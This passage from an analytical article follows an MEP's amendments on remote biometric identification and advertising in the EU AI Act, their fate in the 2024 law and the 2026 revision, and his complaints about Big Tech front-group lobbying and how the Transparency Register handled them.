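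The amendment closest to Tang's earlier campaign would have put AI used "for the delivery of online advertising to internet users" on the high-risk list. Unlike his DSA amendments, it did not distinguish between surveillance and contextual advertising, so software for either would have needed the same paperwork. Another amendment extended the ban on AI that exploits people's vulnerabilities to cover material or economic damage. It would have worked better against manipulative selling because it applied based on the harm rather than the type of software.

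Parliament didn't add advertising to the high-risk list, but it covered related systems. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the lead committees classed AI that influences voters as high-risk, along with the recommender systems of social media platforms with more than 45 million users. The negotiators kept only the entry on voters. Recommender systems stayed under the DSA, which let platforms base recommendations on profiling by default, a rule Tang had tried to change.

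### Remote biometric identification, from proposal to law

Remote biometric identification means recognising people from a distance, for instance by comparing faces on a camera feed with a database. The Commission proposed to ban it only when law enforcement used it live in publicly accessible places. Police could still use it this way to look for specific victims such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find people suspected of serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority had to approve each use in advance, except in urgent cases, and each member state could decide whether to allow such uses at all.

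Tang, Vitanov and four colleagues proposed replacing this with a ban on selling or using any remote biometric identification system that is or may be used in public, private or online spaces. Tang also signed six amendments to delete the paragraphs on conditions, authorisation and national law, which a complete ban would make unnecessary.

Suppose a supermarket compares its customers' faces with photographs of known shoplifters. The Commission's ban didn't cover this, because a shop isn't a police force. The amendment would have prohibited the shop from using the system and anyone from selling it one. It would also have stopped police from running recordings through face recognition the day after a robbery. But the words "may be used" created a difficulty. Much ordinary face-matching software could be connected to a camera in a public place, so a developer might have broken the law because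 of what a customer could do with the product. Another amendment on Tang's list would have classed both live and after-the-fact remote identification as high-risk. That makes sense only as a fallback in case the ban failed, and he had taken the same approach to advertising in the DSA.

Parliament took a similar position on 14 June 2023. It banned live identification in publicly accessible places for everyone. It also banned identification from recordings, except when police prosecute serious crimes with a judge's permission (Pingen 2023, *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*). MEPs adopted the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions (Biometric Update, *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*). They did not adopt the proposed ban on selling the technology or extend the rule to private spaces.

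Most of this was dropped in the trilogues. Like the Commission's proposal, the 2024 law bans only live biometric identification by law enforcement in publicly accessible places, and makes exceptions for finding victims, preventing imminent threats and locating suspects. Its conditions are somewhat stricter. A suspect's alleged crime must be on a fixed list and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, and police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights. Identification from recordings is high-risk but legal, and the supermarket's system falls outside the ban, though the GDPR still applies to it.

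The amendment on face scraping did better. Tang, Vitanov, Benifei and others wanted to ban the creation of biometric databases by untargeted scraping of social media profiles or CCTV footage. Parliament's position included such a ban, and so does the final law, though only for facial images, not voices or other biometric data. Benifei's signature probably mattered more than Tang's. Under the voting list, the amendment would also fall if one from The Left or one from liberal members passed, which suggests that other groups had tabled similar amendments.

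The 2024 law adopted the other bans in part. It forbids AI that infers emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons, whereas Tang had signed an amendment to ban it everywhere without exceptions. That amendment would have stopped job interviewers and border guards from using such software, but also blind people who wanted help reading faces. The law allows lie detectors but classifies them as high-risk. It bans sorting people by their biometric data to infer race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, among other traits, but omits several on Tang's list, such as disability and migration status.

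### The argument over exceptions

The best argument against a complete ban is a case in which nearly everyone would want the technology used. A child disappears at a railway station where cameras are already running, and the police have a photograph. If a judge has approved the search and it ends when the police find the child, the other passengers lose little privacy compared with what the family might lose. The Commission built its exceptions around such cases, and most governments wanted room for them too. Biometric Update's *New compromise amendments for EU AI Act high risk areas* describes Parliament as much stricter than the member states, apart from Germany, which seemed to be moving towards Parliament's view.

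Jörgen Warborn, Arba Kokalari and Tomas Tobé, Swedish members of the European People's Party, went further than the Commission and proposed to delete the ban altogether. They therefore also proposed to delete the paragraphs on conditions and authorisation, as Tang had. The voting list has eight identical amendments to delete one of these paragraphs, including two with Tang's name and one from the Swedish members. Tang's side wanted to rule out any permitted uses, whereas the Swedish members wanted no prohibition. An amendment is therefore evidence of an MEP's views only when read with that MEP's other amendments.

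Opponents of exceptions reply that to find one missing child, the software has to scan every face that passes, and a city has to have installed the cameras, software and database beforehand. Once these exist, each new use requires little extra and is easy to justify. The digital rights group CDT Europe warned that police facial recognition would "become the rule and not the exception" unless MEPs resisted, according to Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*.

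This reply is strong against live scanning of crowds but weaker against searching recordings after a serious crime, where police start with a particular event and a judge can limit the search to it. Parliament roughly followed this distinction, but Tang's amendment did not, and it would have been hard to defend to the victim of a robbery caught on camera. On the broader principle, the resistance that mattered came from the governments rather than Parliament. By June 2022 the liberals had joined the Social Democrats and Greens in pressing for a permanent ban on biometric recognition, according to Biometric Update's *European Parliament asks for proposed amendments to AI Act and gets thousands*.

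The objection for advertising is different: the high-risk category was meant for decisions that can deprive someone of a job, a benefit or their freedom, and one badly chosen advertisement does none of these. Tang's 2020 amendments suggest in reply that the harm lies in millions of small decisions that together reward divisive content. But a check on each product before it goes on sale is poorly suited to that kind of harm, and the DSA's yearly assessment of a whole platform suits it better.

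### The 2026 revision

The bans in the AI Act have applied since February 2025, and most high-risk rules were due to follow in August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses in Annex III. Parliament's lead committees backed a delay on 18 March 2026 by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). Some parts of the revision are unrelated to Tang's amendments, such as the changes to the duty to promote AI literacy in the European Parliament's amendments (2026).

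The delay affects practices that Tang wanted to ban but negotiators classed as high-risk. These include identifying people from recordings, police lie detectors, and emotion recognition outside work and school. Postponing the high-risk rules leaves these systems legal but delays the safeguards that were supposed to make them acceptable. The Commission also proposed to let developers of any AI system use special categories of personal data, under safeguards, to detect and correct bias. The 2024 law allows this only for high-risk systems. The definition Tang signed in 2022 would still determine which data count as sensitive, but more companies could use those data.

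Meanwhile the committees added "nudification" tools, which make sexual images of real people from ordinary photographs, to the list of bans. In April 2026 the presidency of the Council of the EU (2026) asked governments whether they could accept its compromise wording for new prohibitions in Article 5. Tang had proposed no similar ban in 2022. His closest amendment would have removed the exceptions to deepfake labelling for police work, free expression and art, so even a satirist would have had to label a fake video of a politician.

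## Complaints about Big Tech lobbying and what came of them

Tang's work on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act also led to a dispute over how technology companies had lobbied against the two laws. He filed complaints with the EU's Transparency Register on 13 October 2022, together with Christel Schaldemose, the DSA's rapporteur, and René Repasi, according to L'Indipendente's *Google, Meta e Amazon accusate di fare lobby occulta nell'UE* (2022). The three MEPs filed nine complaints against eight organisations. The register is a public database of lobbyists that Parliament, the Council and the Commission run jointly, and organisations that join it must follow a code of conduct.

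### From company to campaign to MEP

Techzine's *EU lawmakers accuse US big tech of shadow lobbying* summarises a Politico report. It lists Google, Meta and Amazon; the trade associations CCIA and IAB Europe; and three groups that spoke for small firms: SME Connect, Allied for Startups and the Connected Commerce Council.

The MEPs alleged that the companies gave the small-business groups money and instructions. The groups then campaigned on the harm the new laws would do to small firms, and MEPs heard what seemed to be the worries of shopkeepers and start-ups. An organisation that works this way is a front group, which appears independent but promotes the interests of a backer it hides or barely discloses. The complaints also described a variant in which CCIA and IAB Europe contacted MEPs on behalf of "Targeting Startups", a campaign that was not on the register.

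One of the better arguments against Tang's proposed ban on surveillance advertising was that small shops can't afford to advertise to everyone. The argument is no weaker if Google paid someone to make it, as it did, but an MEP who gets several letters making it may think that several independent groups have reached the same view. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research centre on multinationals, reports that SME Connect set up a coalition on digital advertising and that its network of supporters includes Amazon, Google and Meta. CCIA is well known in Brussels to represent large technology companies, so the complaint about it makes more sense as an objection to the unregistered campaign than to its membership.

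Tang called the practice "foul play" and said lobbyists must identify themselves because "we need to know who we deal with". The code of conduct requires registrants to identify the clients or members they represent and to give complete, accurate information. A sponsor is not obviously a client or a member, so an association could argue that it had no duty to present itself as Google's representative. But the Transparency Register Management Board took a view closer to Tang's. Its *Annual report on the functioning of the Transparency Register 2022* noted growing public concern about hidden interests and counted sponsorship among the information that registrants should provide.

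Before filing the complaints, Tang sent Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, a letter that Schaldemose and Repasi also signed. According to Techzine's *Big tech 'shadow lobbying' under fire in European Parliament*, they asked for an investigation and for the suspension of any group that had broken the rules. In the complaints, they asked the EU institutions to bar the eight organisations' representatives from entering if the allegations proved true.

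Such a ban would have hurt a company's lobbying, but less than the word "ban" suggests. In 2022 commissioners and their closest staff could meet only registered lobbyists, and Parliament gave long-term access badges only to people from registered organisations. For ordinary MEPs, however, meeting only registered lobbyists was just a recommendation, so a banned company could still have emailed most of them or met them outside Parliament. The ban also could not have applied directly to a campaign such as Targeting Startups, because it was not registered.

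### Google and the Connected Commerce Council

The Connected Commerce Council (3C), which has its head office in Washington, joined the register in August 2021, while Parliament was working on the DSA. Its entry, reproduced in LobbyFacts' *Connected Commerce Council (3C)*, describes a non-profit that promotes small businesses' access to digital tools. In 2022 it had 1,851 European members, all individuals such as sole traders, in 13 EU countries and the United Kingdom. It worked on the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, and told small businesses how the two proposals might affect the tools they used. Google sponsored 3C until 1 May 2022.

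The entry therefore settles whether Google gave 3C money, but not how much. *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German watchdog LobbyControl, explains that companies and trade associations declare their lobbying costs, while organisations that consider themselves non-commercial declare their whole budget and their main funders. 3C registered as a trade association. It declared lobbying costs of at most €10,000 for the year to March 2022 and one lobbyist, who spent a tenth of their working time on lobbying. If those figures are accurate, 3C was a very small part of the campaign against the two laws.

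It is harder to establish who decided what 3C argued. It stopped lobbying on EU policy on the day Google's sponsorship ended, which suggests that it depended on the money. But negotiators had agreed on the DSA in April, so 3C may have finished its work. To prove that Google gave instructions, the MEPs would have needed evidence such as a contract, an email or a draft with Google's edits. The closest public evidence is a Google lobbying document that leaked in 2020. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Lobby watchdogs file complaint against Apple front group* (2023), it highlighted the use of third parties to echo Google's message. This is evidence of a strategy, but it does not show what Google told 3C.

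In the United States, Politico's *Group backed by tech giants claims thousands of members* reported that many of 3C's supposed members had never heard of it. Others took part knowingly. Frankie DiCarlantonio, an Ohio restaurant owner, went on a 3C lobbying trip to Washington in 2019 and told Politico he understood that the group was an "outlet" for Amazon and Google. 3C's director, Retzlaff, asked whether anyone in Congress would consult small businesses about competition law if groups like 3C didn't exist. That's a reasonable question, and DiCarlantonio's worry about regulation may have been sincere, but neither point justifies hiding who paid for the trip.

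3C responded to the MEPs' complaints by saying an earlier inquiry had closed in June 2022. The register's staff often close a case once the organisation has corrected its entry, so the closure doesn't necessarily mean 3C had done nothing wrong. 3C's current entry mentions 2023, so 3C must have revised at least part of it after the MEPs complained. The entry doesn't give a reason for the revision.

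### How the register handled complaints

The register's Secretariat, which investigates complaints, had not decided any of the MEPs' nine complaints by February 2023, and their eventual outcome doesn't seem to be public. The Management Board's report for 2022 gives only totals. The Secretariat received 65 complaints that year, up from 29 in 2021, and found 55 of them admissible. It closed 44 after the organisations cooperated and was still investigating 11 at the end of December. If it found all nine of the MEPs' complaints admissible, they made up most of those 11. It penalised nobody for breaking the code in 2022, though it suspended organisations based in Russia as a precaution after the invasion of Ukraine. Google, Meta and Amazon were on the register in May 2026, so any ban the Secretariat may have imposed on them had ended by then.

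A later ruling gives some idea of how closely the Secretariat looked at hidden links. A consumer organisation had complained about a consultancy and an association that campaigned against Nutri-Score, a nutrition label for food. The same person had founded and managed both, but neither declared a link to the other. The consultancy told the Secretariat that it had no clients with interests in food policy. The association said that it had no budget, members or affiliates, though other organisations sometimes gave it "assistance". The Secretariat accepted both explanations and closed the cases without asking who those organisations were or what they had done.

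In February 2024 the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the Secretariat of the EU Transparency Register handled complaints* found maladministration. Emily O'Reilly, whose role as Ombudsman was to investigate complaints about EU institutions, wrote that the Secretariat should have asked more questions about the answers it received. The Secretariat had also decided that one person running two organisations was not enough to make them "affiliated". O'Reilly thought the term should cover any clear and relevant relationship, and suggested that the Secretariat check doubtful answers against independent sources.

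Her ruling did not concern Tang's complaints, which the Secretariat may have investigated more thoroughly, but a complaint about a front group depends on the same kind of evidence. If investigators ask an association whether Google controls it and accept a denial, they will almost never find a front group. The European Parliament replied in *Actions taken by the Transparency Register Secretariat* that the Secretariat had investigated thoroughly and had used public company databases to check what it was told. Parliament accepted that the guidance on affiliation needed to be clearer, and the Secretariat revised it.

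The Secretariat had the equivalent of ten full-time staff in 2022, for more than 12,000 registered organisations. It has been much better at correcting figures than at finding out who controls the organisations. In September 2022 Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that monitors lobbying, and LobbyControl sent it 431 suspicious entries. Of these, 3% turned out to be correct, organisations corrected 59%, and the Secretariat removed the other 38%.

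Amazon also corrected its figures after a complaint, though this one came from Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and SOMO in December 2023, not from Tang. According to Euronews (2024), Amazon raised its declared spending for 2023 from €2.75 million to at least €4.5 million and then to €5 million. The Secretariat also asked Amazon to declare its relationship with think tanks. LobbyControl (2025) reported that Allied for Startups, one of the groups in the MEPs' complaints, had to correct its entry in 2025 after the watchdogs complained that it had understated its budget. Neither correction establishes whether companies secretly used small-business groups to speak for them, as Tang alleged.

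The Secretariat does sometimes suspend organisations after a complaint. It suspended MCC Brussels, a think tank with links to Viktor Orbán, after Corporate Europe Observatory complained that the think tank had not disclosed its budget and funding sources (*Orbán-linked Brussels think tank loses access to EU institutions*, The Brussels Times). MCC Brussels denied any wrongdoing. Missing financial information is easier to prove than a secret instruction, which may be why this complaint got further.

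### The LobbyLeaks hotline

The nine complaints came about six months after negotiators had agreed on the DSA, too late to affect how MEPs judged the small-business campaigns. On 2 February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl launched LobbyLeaks, a website where people could anonymously report lobbying they suspected of breaking the code of conduct or taking place outside the register. Corporate Europe Observatory's *LobbyLeaks, new hotline to expose shady Big Tech lobbying, is launched* (2023) credits the MEPs' complaints as an inspiration for the site.

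Tang supported the launch and promoted the hotline, but the two watchdogs ran it. In EUobserver's *MEPs launch anonymous drop-box for shady lobbying secrets*, he called it an "early-alert" system and asked MEPs' assistants, Commission officials and industry insiders to send tips. According to Agence Europe's *Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl launch a website to gather information*, the hotline's supporters in Parliament came from four political groups. The founders of the Tracking-free Ads Coalition came from the same four groups.

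An anonymous hotline can help with the problem 3C's entry leaves unresolved, because an employee who has seen a sponsor rewrite an association's letter can report it without losing their job. The watchdogs still have to verify any tip, and a rival company could send a false one. In July 2023 the watchdogs filed their own complaint against ACT, an association of app developers that they called a front group for Apple, and asked the Secretariat to remove it from the register.

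### Counting the money

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl have also added up the lobbying spending that the technology industry declares in the register. The total rose from €97 million a year in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025 (Agence Europe, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*, 2025). Meta spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple spent €7 million each (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). The number of full-time equivalent lobbyists grew from 699 to 890 in two years (The Brussels Times, *Big tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*).

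Companies declare their lobbying spending in ranges. For the 2025 total, the watchdogs took the lowest figure in each range, according to the news report *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure*. This avoids overstating the total if the declarations are honest, but many are too high or too low. In February 2025 the two groups challenged 28 entries from various industries. The organisations that had filed them corrected 17, the Secretariat removed seven, and four were right, according to The Brussels Times' *Major companies found to be misreporting EU lobbying spending*. LobbyControl values the changes at €47.7 million. Only €2.45 million of that was spending companies had left out; the rest came from reducing or removing inflated entries.

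For their 2026 ranking, the watchdogs counted only companies and associations that declared at least €1 million, and dropped 16 entries that looked implausibly high. The 23 largest technology lobbyists declared €73 million, 58% more than in 2020. The €151 million total covered a broader group, so the lower figure doesn't mean spending fell. LobbyControl describes technology as "by far" the biggest spender, but the financial industry declared €66.75 million by the same method.

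Amazon's declared lobbying spending rose more than any other technology company's, by €7.25 million since 2020 to €9 million. Some of that growth probably reflects better reporting, since Amazon nearly doubled its declared figure for 2023 although its actual spending had not changed. The general rise is still hard to dismiss, because Apple's declared spending grew by €6 million over the same period and Meta's by €5.75 million.

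MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reports that large technology companies held an average of three lobbying meetings a day in the first half of 2025, and that AI was the subject technology lobbyists raised most. Meeting counts show who had access and roughly what they discussed, but not whether anyone changed their mind, and they leave out unrecorded conversations. The European Court of Auditors (2024) recommended that the institutions also publish unscheduled meetings if lobbying takes place in them.

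Money is only part of how companies lobby. *Platform lobbying*, an academic study of the DSA negotiations, describes five strategies: seeking access to officials, building coalitions, mobilising users or other supporters, public relations, and funding other organisations. The MEPs' complaints concerned a combination of these. Meta ran a similar campaign in September 2024, when it coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI" in the name of European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the signatories worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it.

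### The dispute over the Digital Omnibus

The Commission's proposal to postpone the AI Act's high-risk rules is part of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package that would also loosen parts of the GDPR and the rules on cookies. In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the package was largely the result of lobbying by technology companies and their associations. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that the two groups called the package an "unprecedented attack" on digital rights. The Centre invited Google, Meta, Microsoft, CCIA and others to respond.

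The watchdogs compared the proposal with the industry's demands and found that many matched. Small firms appeared in this campaign too, as the companies' message included exemptions for them (Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*). The watchdogs also counted the participants in five workshops the Commission held while preparing the package. Of the 138, 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. The Commission had good reason to ask companies which rules were hard to follow, since they have to apply them, but it needed more than nine civil society participants to hear properly from the people those rules protect.

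The matching demands are weaker evidence, because the Commission had other reasons to act. In September 2024 Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness, which the Commission had requested, singled out data protection and the AI Act as targets for deregulation. Lobbyists may have persuaded officials, or may have asked for what officials already wanted. Meta did not get everything it asked for. In a paper for Ireland's presidency of the Council, it wrote that the package "falls significantly short" and called for a complete overhaul of the EU's digital rules.

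Companies have also sought help from Washington, a form of pressure that a count of lobbying meetings in Brussels would miss. In February 2025 the Meta lobbyist Joel Kaplan said the company would turn to President Trump if it felt EU rules discriminated against it, and a week later Mark Zuckerberg urged US senators to push back against laws such as the DSA. In March 2026 Commission president Ursula von der Leyen intervened to postpone a €1 billion fine against Google under the Digital Markets Act, reportedly to avoid American retaliation.
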